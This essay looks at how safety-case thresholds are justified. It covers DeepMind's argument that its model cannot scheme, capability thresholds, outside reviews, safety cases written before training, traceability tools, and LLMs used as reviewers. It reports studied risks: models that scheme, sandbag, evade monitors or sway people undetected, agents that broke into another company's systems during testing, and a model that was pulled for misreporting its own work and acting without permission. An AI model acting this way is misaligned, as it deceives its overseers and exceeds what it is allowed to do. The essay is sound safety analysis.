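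The reviewers criticise the lack of a justified period of validity, but an appendix shows that DeepMind gave one. Phuong and colleagues expected the argument to hold for "immediate successors" of the models they tested, within four months. But they did not tie this expectation to any measurable sign, so an engineer could not tell from a new model's behaviour whether the argument still applied.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a better way to set such a limit. Their hypothetical developer allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and supporting software, and for a set amount of further training, measured relative to the computing power used for the original training. Once the model has used up either allowance, the developer must write a new safety case. They give no derivation for these figures either, but someone can at least check whether the model is still within them.

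The limit matters more here than for a car, because the argument relies on weaknesses that DeepMind's own engineers have good reason to overcome. A model that understands its situation and plans well is more useful to customers. SMIRK's developers had no comparable reason to make their detector miss more pedestrians.

### Why those abilities, and why that much of them?

Phuong and colleagues cite expert consensus and two sources for the claim that a model needs at least basic situational awareness to scheme. Barrett and colleagues read both sources. One, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, describes a model that deceives its overseers by reasoning about its own training. This supports the idea that a scheming model needs some awareness but doesn't establish how much. The other, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, also discusses failures that need no awareness, such as a model that has learned the wrong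 goal.

The objection to the second source is weaker than it looks. A model that has merely learned the wrong goal isn't scheming, so such failures count only against the wider claim in DeepMind's diagram, not against a claim about scheming. The objection about the level of awareness is stronger. DeepMind cites three further papers that show this level can be measured or connect it to harmful action, but none shows that danger starts at "basic" awareness. Two sources are also weak evidence of a consensus.

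The claim about stealth depends on a comparison with employees. Phuong and colleagues write that ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company. An AI model under similar oversight would therefore need to be as stealthy as those few to succeed. Their diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as support, but the reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph.

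The comparison holds only if AI models are supervised at least as closely as people and resemble people in the ways that matter for supervision. DeepMind's own researchers doubted both conditions. They noted that a model works much faster than a person, that it may produce more code than anyone can review, and that a company may cut oversight to save money. One of their tests also gave reason for doubt, as current models swayed people's decisions without being noticed between 35% and 56% of the time.

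The "top human-level" threshold comes with a reason, unlike many of SMIRK's thresholds. The reason is an analogy that its authors partly doubted, and they didn't explain why they kept the threshold anyway.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

To challenge the claim about employees, Barrett and colleagues looked for people who had caused severe harm under ordinary oversight without special stealth. They found two cases they call especially clear. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

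Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers' own test requires. The CrowdStrike incident easily meets that test but falls far short of OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. Neither would probably fit DeepMind's description of an incident that significantly harms humanity. The counter-examples therefore depend on a definition that the reviewers had to supply themselves. DeepMind could answer both by naming a higher figure, but it would then have to admit that its safety case does not cover a disaster on the scale of CrowdStrike.

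Both cases were also accidents, whereas DeepMind's comparison is about people who intend harm. An accident can still be relevant, since checks that miss a disastrous mistake might also miss the same change made on purpose. But software companies approve enormous numbers of changes, and very few end this badly. The two cases show that ordinary checks sometimes fail, but not that a saboteur could rely on them failing.

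How much this matters depends on what DeepMind meant. The reviewers understood that the company had worded its main claim broadly on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. On that reading, accidents count as much as sabotage, and the CrowdStrike outage is a counter-example to "cannot". If the claim is only that deliberate sabotage would almost certainly fail, one or two accidents can't refute it, and the reviewers would need to know how often sabotage succeeds.

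An appendix mentions a third case that fits better. A trader at the French bank Société Générale hid unauthorised bets that cost the bank billions of euros. He clearly intended to deceive his employer, and the loss exceeds the reviewers' limit. But he did need stealth, and it is hard to judge whether he had as much as "the most skilled people" because DeepMind has not defined that level either.

The reviewers also describe ways in which a model could do great damage without either ability. In one, an engineer gives a coding assistant too much access, and a colleague approves its change to some settings, which later brings down cloud services used by airlines and hospitals. They rate this as moderately plausible unless the company has added further protection. The risk is serious, but it comes from a mistake rather than scheming, and DeepMind treats mistakes as a separate category. DeepMind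 could fairly leave it out of a safety case limited to scheming, as long as it said so there and addressed the risk in another document.

### What the tests can support

A failed test is strong evidence that a model lacks an ability only if a model with that ability would probably have passed. Suppose that a model without situational awareness fails a certain test 95% of the time, and a model with it fails 60% of the time because the test also demands other skills (these figures are again invented). One failure then multiplies the odds that the model lacks awareness by only 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6. Failing three independent tests of this kind would multiply the odds by about four, and failing eleven would multiply them by about 157.

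The difference matters because Barrett and colleagues conclude that nine of the eleven awareness tests check essentially the same thing, leaving about three distinct tests. Most of the tests also take place in a single session, so they would miss awareness that a model builds up over many sessions.

The reviewers think two of the five tests provide most of the evidence about stealth. The other three depend at least as much on persuasion or planning as on stealth. For both abilities, the reviewers judge that the results moderately support the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the ability in these tests, and weakly support the claim that it lacked the ability in real use. They published no numbers because any figures would have been highly subjective and the tests overlap.

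The pass mark for the awareness tests has no firm basis. The reviewers describe it as arbitrary and possibly too low, but don't propose a better one. DeepMind itself called thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" and warned readers to take its human results "with a pinch of salt". Admitting that a number is arbitrary is better than hiding it, but the record should also show whether a different number would change the conclusion. Gemini passed two of the eleven tests, so DeepMind could have listed in one sentence the pass marks at which Gemini would still have failed.

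Two of the reviewers' demands seem too strict. One is that DeepMind should have proved that the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The reviewers are right to criticise DeepMind for taking no steps against a problem it had acknowledged. But proof seems too much to ask, given that OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) still listed sandbagging among the areas where the company was working on threat models and advanced tests.

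They also point out that systems able to cause severe harm must typically be shown to have a failure probability of around one in a billion, and that no known method can show this by testing from the outside alone. The second claim is surely correct, since showing such a rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion trials without a failure. But they give no unit for the figure, such as per hour or per task, and do not derive it for an AI model. They borrowed it from other industries, much as the SMIRK team borrowed its 93%.

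### What the reviewers credited, and what the safety case was for

Barrett and colleagues praise DeepMind's clear main claim, its thoughtful tests and its decision to release them, and say the company was unusually open about its argument and its weak points. DeepMind had itself raised ten of the 20 doubts on their published list. The reviewers attribute the gaps in the safety case to the state of the whole field, and they worry that harsh criticism could discourage other companies from publishing.

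The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make any decisions. The information sheet published with Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but a later version of DeepMind's safety framework calls the company's approach to misalignment exploratory. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision. If Phuong and colleagues meant it as a research sketch, several of the gaps are forgivable.

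Google did rely on the results in public, however. *Gemini 2.5* lists the stealth and awareness scores among its safety results and concludes that the model is "unlikely to pose significant risk of severe harm". Because Google draws this conclusion from the tests, it should expect readers to hold the argument behind them to a high standard. The review reports no comments from DeepMind on the draft, and DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply.

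### Where developers draw capability lines

DeepMind's argument addressed one kind of danger. For others, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, the large developers rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards.

In its 2025 update, OpenAI reduced its levels to two. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" capability if it could introduce unprecedented ones. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

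The distinction between the levels is reasonable but leaves a lot to judgement. Suppose a model takes an hour to find a software flaw that an expert team would need a year to find. One engineer could say that the model speeds up an old danger, and another that attacks on that scale are new. For each classification, the company would have to record which view it took and why.

OpenAI has since used both levels in computer security. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High as a precaution. In September, it classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical. That decision also began as a precaution, after OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra might have critical abilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI then applied its strictest controls to Astra and extended monitoring to all use of the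 model with tools.

A company can classify a model as Critical too early or too late, much as a pedestrian detector can raise a false alarm or miss a person. Classifying too early wastes time and money. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered, and that tighter security significantly delayed research. Classifying too late may leave a dangerous model running without adequate protection. When the evidence is unclear, it is usually better to risk classifying too early.

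A precautionary label also means the company must show that its safeguards are good enough, instead of showing that the model lacks a dangerous ability. This is the only option for a Critical model, because OpenAI has no higher level for the model to fall below. "As a precaution" is still an incomplete reason, because a reader would want to know which evidence was missing and what result would have let the company decide the other way.

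Anthropic has found that its Claude Opus 5.5 model reached CB-1, a threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but not the higher CB-2. A few clear successes can show that a model has reached a threshold, but to show that it hasn't, a company needs many failures and a good reason to think that a capable model would have succeeded. DeepMind faced the same difficulty.

Google sets an alert threshold below each of its critical levels as a safety margin. It assumes that if a model stays below the alert threshold, models developed before the next round of testing will stay below the critical level. Whether this is safe depends on how fast models improve between tests. OpenAI went from its first model rated High in computer security to its first rated Critical in about seven months, so a margin that once covered a year of progress might now cover much less than a year.

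Developers also change what the thresholds cover. In 2025, OpenAI listed five criteria for the risks it would track. A risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. In the same update, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and into its usage policies and investigations of misuse. It did not explain which of the five criteria persuasion fails, so anyone who had relied on the old category would have to guess. In a separate document, OpenAI (2026) relates its practices to Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice.

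### Reviewers with more access

METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, had far better access when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk. Anthropic gave it drafts with and without the planned redactions. METR asked follow-up questions about the arguments and received further unpublished evidence in writing and in conversation, which led to several revisions of both the report and the review. METR also commented on what Anthropic had removed from the public version. In March 2026, it published another review, this time of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6.

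With access of this kind, DeepMind's reviewers could have resolved many of the questions that held them up. A reviewer can ask, for example, what "internal deployment" means. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) even includes "deep, secure access to non-public information" in its definition of an audit.

Readers have to trust METR about evidence that only it has seen, although its remarks on the removed passages give them some idea of what they are missing. They can check Barrett and colleagues' criticisms for themselves against DeepMind's paper, as with the counter-examples above. A reviewer who depends on a company's cooperation may also find it harder to be blunt, because it could lose access, a risk that reviewers working only from a public paper don't face.

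OpenAI went further in November 2026, when it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter article *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms and quotes both sides. Apollo is sending six people to work inside the company for four months. If they work full time, that is 24 person-months, six times what DeepMind's reviewers had. The Apollo team will examine, among other things, whether training has given models a reason to work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.

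OpenAI can black out confidential information in Apollo's reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer tells Apollo why a threshold is 0.5, and nobody ever wrote the reason down, Apollo may be unable to report it, though it can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

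Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement and the choice of organisations, but argues that it falls short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

### Safety cases before training

Most safety cases support a decision to put something into use. In July 2026, during testing, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model could evidently do damage before anyone decided to release it. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results.

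OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

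The most detailed account of the procedure is Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Once the training team has written its safety case, another staff member looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist, the head of safety and a head or vice-president of research, then review the case, and each can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case's claims are true.

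This would fill several of the gaps in DeepMind's case. The dissenting report and the reply to it would show which objections the team had considered, and the veto would show who accepted the result. The guidelines also set a much more useful limit on a safety case's validity than four months. Bu reports that if someone discovers a problem that could undermine the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must immediately start its plan for pausing all affected runs.

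According to The Indian Express, the guidelines tell developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set "specific blocking thresholds", meaning levels at which training may not go ahead. A team would still need to justify the level it chose. If it blocked a run at 10% and not at 5%, the dissenting report would be a good place to ask why.

A reviewer with a veto would also face considerable pressure. The three senior leaders all work for the company that wants the model, and a veto could delay the company by months while competitors continue. Bu reports that OpenAI wants to count safety in the performance reviews of those responsible for a run, which may help but doesn't make them independent.

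OpenAI also announced in late September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems told the *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, that the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission. This reason is clear and uses the previous model as the benchmark, but such a benchmark doesn't show whether the previous model was good enough. If each new model only has to match the last one, an early mistake in setting the standard will carry over to all of them.

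By November OpenAI was describing safety cases as part of its practice. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. The company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research, when it is less certain of the model's aims, and more on alignment later. The reasons for accepting the risk therefore change between stages, so a safety case for one stage can't simply be reused for the next. Oversight of these reviews is less definite. OpenAI says the determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of its foundation's board.

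InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a new kind of capability threshold at the end of November. They want shared standards to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before a model passed each limit. For the first limit, the main condition would be that people can still monitor what the model is doing, because OpenAI has found this harder as models improve.

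They would base the limits on perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. Any developer can calculate it, and it does not depend on a particular list of dangerous tasks.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges two serious drawbacks. Laboratories can't easily compare their perplexity figures, and perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing the limit. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its own models over time, but the figures come from its internal code, and InfoCom notes that outsiders can't verify them.

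## Attempts to make the reasons traceable

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had to guess at some of the company's reasons. Researchers have tried to preserve such reasons by deriving each limit from the one above it, recording doubts about the argument on a standard form, or keeping a short file for every design decision.

### From leaving the lane to an accuracy of 0.889

AMLAS does not specify how to write requirements that others can trace. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from the University of York, works through an example in which a car keeps itself in the centre of its lane on a US highway at 31 m/s (about 70 mph). A learned detector finds the lane markings in the camera image, a tracker estimates how far the car is from the centre, and a controller steers.

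One approach is to write each requirement on the detector in a fixed format, with separate fields for the conditions, the metric, the limit, the number of images it covers, the accepted probability of failure and the confidence in that probability. Separating the limit from the probability would have prevented the confusion over "99%" in the stop-sign requirement written for ISO/PAS 8800.

| Level | Limit | Where it comes from |
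|---|---|---|
| Car | Leaves the safe part of the road with a probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour | Risk budgets from an earlier safety model for self-driving cars |
| Perception system | Misjudges the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 m for over 143 frames in a row, with a probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour | A calculation of the safe area; published failure rates of components |
| Lane detector | Stays within the same 0.66 m; probability of failing for 143 frames below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | The perception limit; the same failure rates |
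| Model | Accuracy of at least 0.889 | A calculation that gives 0.973, then relaxed |

A reader can trace the 0.889 to a risk target, which nobody can do for SMIRK's 93%, and can also check the steps. The car is 1.8 m wide and the lane 3.7 m, so a centred car has 0.95 m on each side, and an error of 0.66 m would leave 0.29 m. That looks plausible, although Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the full calculation for a later paper.

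The step from 143 frames to an accuracy is much weaker. They assume that errors become more likely as a failure continues, by a factor of 1.05, and conclude that the initial error rate must be below 0.027. They don't print the formula, but one version reproduces their result. If *p* is the chance of misreading the first frame, and each later frame is 5% more likely to go wrong than the one before, the chance of misreading all 143 is

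*p* × 1.05*p* × 1.05²*p* × … × 1.05¹⁴²*p* = *p*¹⁴³ × 1.05¹⁰¹⁵³.

Setting this equal to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ gives *p* = 0.027. But with that value, the computed probability of an error passes 1 at the 76th frame and reaches about 27 at the last. If it is capped at 1, the same target allows an initial error rate of about 0.24, or an accuracy of 76%. So if they used this formula, the 0.973 is wrong, and the corrected figure depends heavily on the 1.05, for which they give no reason.

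Shahbeigi and colleagues then choose 0.889 instead of 0.973, calling it a "practical lower bound" that accounts for other safeguards in the car and for offline test results. This permits four times as many errors, and they give no figures for the safeguards or the tests.

They also require the model to find more than 91% of real markings, and more than 99.5% of its detections to be real. They derive these limits from an error rate of 2.7%, not the 11.1% they have just allowed. They also allow the detector to report no marking in at most 79.8% of frames. This limit follows from the requirement for fewer than 94 such frames in a row if frames are independent, since 0.798⁹⁴ is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Pai also assumed independence for images of a taxiway sign, and the assumption is just as doubtful on a stretch of road with worn paint. It also contradicts the growing error rate in the previous step.

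The last limit has the wrong unit. The mean squared error in the position of a marking must be below "0.66 m", but a squared error is measured in square metres. A limit of 0.66 m² would allow a typical error of about 0.81 m, which is more than the car can tolerate. To keep the typical error below 0.66 m, the limit would have to be about 0.44 m².

These problems are serious, but a reviewer can find them only because Shahbeigi and colleagues wrote the chain down. They also sensibly require developers to start again after any reproducible failure in validation, because such a failure invalidates the earlier assumptions. They want developers to label conditions they decide to ignore, such as air temperature, so that a reviewer can question the decision. They did not train a model against the requirements, and they report no trial in which other engineers used the method or tried to follow the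 chain.

### The difference between a link and a reason

Shahbeigi and colleagues include a traceability table with columns for the justification of each step, which most such tables lack. For the value 0.889, the table refers to a marker, J1, in the section on model requirements. But the only J1 in the text of the accepted manuscript appears to be in the previous section, beside a remark about correct detections that doesn't explain the value.

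Even a correct link explains little about why a number was chosen. It records that two items are related, such as a test and the requirement it checks, or a requirement and the hazard it addresses. Software can use these links to list every requirement without a test, or every test to repeat after a change. But if someone changed SMIRK's limit on missed pedestrians from 7% to 20%, every cross in its traceability matrix would stay where it is. The reason for the limit would no longer fit, because it has to explain why the limit is 7% and not 20%.

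Linking the safety argument to the models that engineers use in design has the same limitation. *Assurance Cases to face the complexity of ML-based systems verification* (2024) describes and illustrates a way to connect engineering activities and their products with the properties expected of the system and the evidence for them. In the depot, engineers could use such links to find the arguments that mention the laser scanner before removing it. But somebody would first have to record that the company accepted a 2% miss rate because of the scanner.

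### Defeater Cards

A safety case consists mostly of reasons to believe it. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard form for documenting defeaters, the doubts that could undermine the case. They reviewed 46 papers to derive 16 criteria for documenting a doubt well.

| Heading | Fields |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Identifier, tag, type, version, date, status |
| What? | The claim or evidence in doubt, a description of the doubt, its source |
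| Why? | Rationale, underlying assumptions, severity and potential impact |
| Who? | Automated tools used, expertise of the people involved |
| When? | Trigger, frequency, phase of the system's life |
| Where? | Component, operating conditions |
| How? | Monitoring and mitigation, how reliable the mitigation is, its limitations, remaining risks |
| Comments | Notes |

One sample card concerns a drone that flies out of its operator's sight and combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The safety case assumes that several sensors are more reliable than one. The card's rationale is that combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors and make the drone switch between avoiding an object and ignoring it. The proposed remedy keeps the camera from pointing too close to the sun, but it isn't available on every airframe, so some risk of missing an aircraft remains.

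A sceptical reader can test an entry this specific. The card records a breach of a two-second limit because the drone reacted more than 1.5 seconds late in two of eight test flights, but a delay of 1.6 seconds would be within that limit. The remedy also deals only with glare, although the problem description includes partly hidden objects and radar clutter.

The card's "Why?" section gives the reason for the doubt, but nothing on the card explains why the limit is two seconds. A reviewer would have to raise the missing reason as a separate doubt. For SMIRK, that doubt could be "nobody has shown that 93% is high enough", with the brake's failure to detect a pedestrian as the potential impact. The doubts that DeepMind's reviewers listed could also go on such cards.

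Gohar and colleagues recommend recording contributors' expertise but not their names, to protect their privacy. SMIRK's partners worried about liability and might have accepted this. But the form has no field for the person who accepts the remaining risk.

The evidence that the cards work is thin. Gohar and colleagues present two worked examples, the drone and a circuit made of DNA, and have published twelve more cards covering seven systems. They say that the format led people to write cards that reviewers could understand, but they base this on their own experience and leave user studies to future work. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team fills in cards for minor doubts and leaves out the serious ones. Reviewers can't rule this out by checking that the cards are well completed.

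### Records of design decisions

Software architects record reasons more directly, in architecture decision records that each describe one decision, the situation that led to it and its consequences. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), a report on a focus group, traces the idea to templates by Tyree and Akerman with explicit places for rationale and assumptions. Michael Nygard introduced a lighter version, a short text file that engineers keep under version control. An engineer who changes a threshold can then change the recorded reason in the same step, and a reviewer can see both changes together.

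*RAD-AI* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) adapts these records to learned components. It adds seven fields, which cover the alternative models, the dataset, fairness, the model's expected lifetime, the retraining trigger, explainability and the legal position. The sample record is for a service that plans public transport routes. Its developers chose decision trees over a neural network because a public service should be able to explain its predictions, and they accepted that the trees are worse at modelling sequences.

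This is a clear account of a trade-off, though it lacks figures for how much worse the trees are. The same record gives no reasons for its thresholds. The developers must retrain the model when its average error exceeds 5.5 minutes for three days in a row, and the quality of its predictions may differ by at most 15% between districts. The template also has no field for a hazard or for the person who approved the decision, so a team would have to add both before using it in a safety case.

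Six software architects scored how well Larsen and Moghaddam's whole documentation framework, which includes the decision records, covers ten categories drawn from Annex IV of the EU's AI Act. The average rose from 7.3 out of 20 for arc42, a widely used documentation template, to 18.5 for the extended version. Agreement between the architects was good, but they scored whether the framework has a place for the information, not whether anyone had filled it in well. A high score is also unsurprising because Larsen and Moghaddam used gaps in meeting Annex IV to design the extensions, a circularity they acknowledge.

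Carmakers face a similar problem when they start designing a vehicle before they know everything about its parts. In *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms*, Mohan (2018) worked with the truck maker Scania to develop a method for handling the architectural assumptions that ISO 26262 requires early in development. The method separates what engineers know, or assume for the sake of the analysis, from what new knowledge could still change, so a later reader can see which decisions to revisit first.

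Mohan tried the method in several case studies with senior architects at Scania. The method revealed weaknesses in the architecture that the company's earlier, less systematic methods had missed, and Scania commissioned a prototype tool to support it. This is better evidence than a coverage score because practising engineers used the method on their own designs, but the favourable judgement comes from the company that took part in the research.

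### A decision record for SMIRK's 0.448

The author constructed the record below; it is not a document from the SMIRK project. Entries marked "public" come from the published safety case, those marked "blank" are missing from the public file, and those marked "suggested" are inferences from the team's design and test results.

| Field | Entry | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Value | The detector reports a pedestrian at a confidence of 0.448 or more | Public |
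| Hazard | Ghost braking, which the driver cannot counteract; missed pedestrians, for whom the driver can still brake | Public |
| Requirement | At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m; at most 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 m | Public |
| Reason for these limits | | Blank |
| Options considered | Other settings, with the misses and false positives at each | Blank |
| Reason for the choice | At 0.448, false positives in the tuning data were 0.1% per image | Public, but covers only one kind of error |
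| Data and model version | 27,843 images held back from the development data; the trained YOLOv5s network | Public |
| Assumptions | Other objects on the road will look like the cylinders in the development data | Suggested |
| Approver | | Blank |
| Reopen the decision if | Someone retrains the detector, adds or removes a later check, or finds more than 0.1% false positives on new data | Suggested |

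The options would be the easiest missing entry to fill in, because an engineer could run the public evaluation command at several settings and copy the results into the record. Only the people who were there can supply the reason for the limits and the name of the approver.

Two of the suggested events occurred. The detector exceeded the false-positive limit on new data, and the team then added the anomaly detector. With the anomaly detector in place, SMIRK stayed well under the limit, so the original reason for 0.448 no longer applied, and there was room for a lower setting that would miss fewer people.

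Changing the setting would have helped little, though, because the anomaly detector caused nearly all the misses within 50 m. An engineer who reopened the record would soon have turned to the anomaly detector's own threshold of 0.004.

### Cost, upkeep and retraining

A record like this takes perhaps an hour if the engineer still remembers the decision, but that is a guess. Neither Larsen and Moghaddam nor Gohar and colleagues measured how long their forms take to complete. Larsen and Moghaddam plan to measure this in a study of 10 to 15 architects documenting real systems.

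*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that a safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, and that a large safety case can take several months to write and maintain. Reviewers may have to find the argument in these documents before they can assess it, so some mainly check the presentation.

Outside assessors can recover some missing reasons by asking for them. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed an assessment that includes set interview questions and a table of who is responsible for what at each stage. They tried it on a company's document-labelling tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing support, and discussed it with six experts. They report early signs that the assessment is usable and finds problems specific to a system.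 They also found that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters. Neither tool had a physical safety function, so the trial provides little evidence about how much work it takes to keep a safety case up to date.

Recorded reasons are hardest to maintain when a model is retrained. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, argue that engineers cannot work out in detail what retraining has changed inside a model, so they must validate the whole system again. Their argument is based on how neural networks work rather than on measurements, but it seems right for safety-critical components. If so, engineers must revisit every decision that relies on a test result after retraining, even where the threshold stays the same.

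A team can do this by hand for one pedestrian detector, but some companies have too many models. Larsen and Moghaddam describe Michelangelo, Uber's general machine-learning platform, which ran more than 5,000 models. If each model had ten decision records and engineers retrained it monthly (both figures are invented), somebody would have to recheck 600,000 records a year. Uber's engineers could instead write rules that release a model automatically, for example when its average error is 5 or less. Such a rule applies the same limit to every new version, but it does not by itself show whether the reason for choosing 5 still holds.

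Monitoring can help with part of this. Uber cut the time it took to detect a data shift from 45 days to two, and an alert about such a shift could prompt engineers to reopen the decision records that depend on the data. Larsen and Moghaddam's framework includes places for retraining triggers and the approval of retrained models. But they did not follow any records through an actual retraining, so it remains unknown how often engineers would update the reasons.

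### Language models as reviewers

If people don't have time to check every record, a language model might do some of the checking. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on four published assurance cases. These included one for a pump that delivers painkillers and one for the part of Baidu's Apollo driving system that predicts how other road users will move. Each model reviewed each case against each of four criteria, five times under each of three styles of instruction, which produced 960 reviews.

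One of the researchers then rated every review for how informative, coherent and useful it was, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). DeepSeek-R1 with step-by-step instructions and an example had the best average, 1.95, and GPT-4o with basic instructions had the worst, 3.59. DeepSeek-R1's average combines about 1.2 for informativeness with about 2.7 for usefulness, so its explanations were much more informative than they were useful to someone trying to improve the safety case.

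The models also scored each safety case themselves, and their scores agreed hardly better than chance. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. It ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. A developer who didn't like one model's verdict could easily get a different one from another model.

All four models missed some unsupported claims, although finding such gaps is among the simpler parts of a review. In the pump's safety case, two different claims were labelled G3. DeepSeek correctly reported that one of them, about giving too much of the drug, had no evidence. Gemini reported that both lacked evidence, although the other was supported. The models also flagged documents that existed but that the researchers had not given them. This matters for thresholds because the reason for a limit is often in such a document.

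The study cannot show what share of the real flaws the models found, because nobody had a complete list of flaws to compare with. A more direct test would be to remove the reasons for some limits from a good safety case and count how often a reviewer, human or machine, notices. The four models were released between May 2024 and May 2025. Current models would probably do better, but that would have to be tested.

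*What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* describes a focus group whose participants reported using AI to generate decision records, but insisted on human judgement for the reasons behind the decisions. Their caution makes sense for SMIRK, because a model asked to supply the missing reasons for 0.448 could easily produce a convincing one that nobody on the team had considered.
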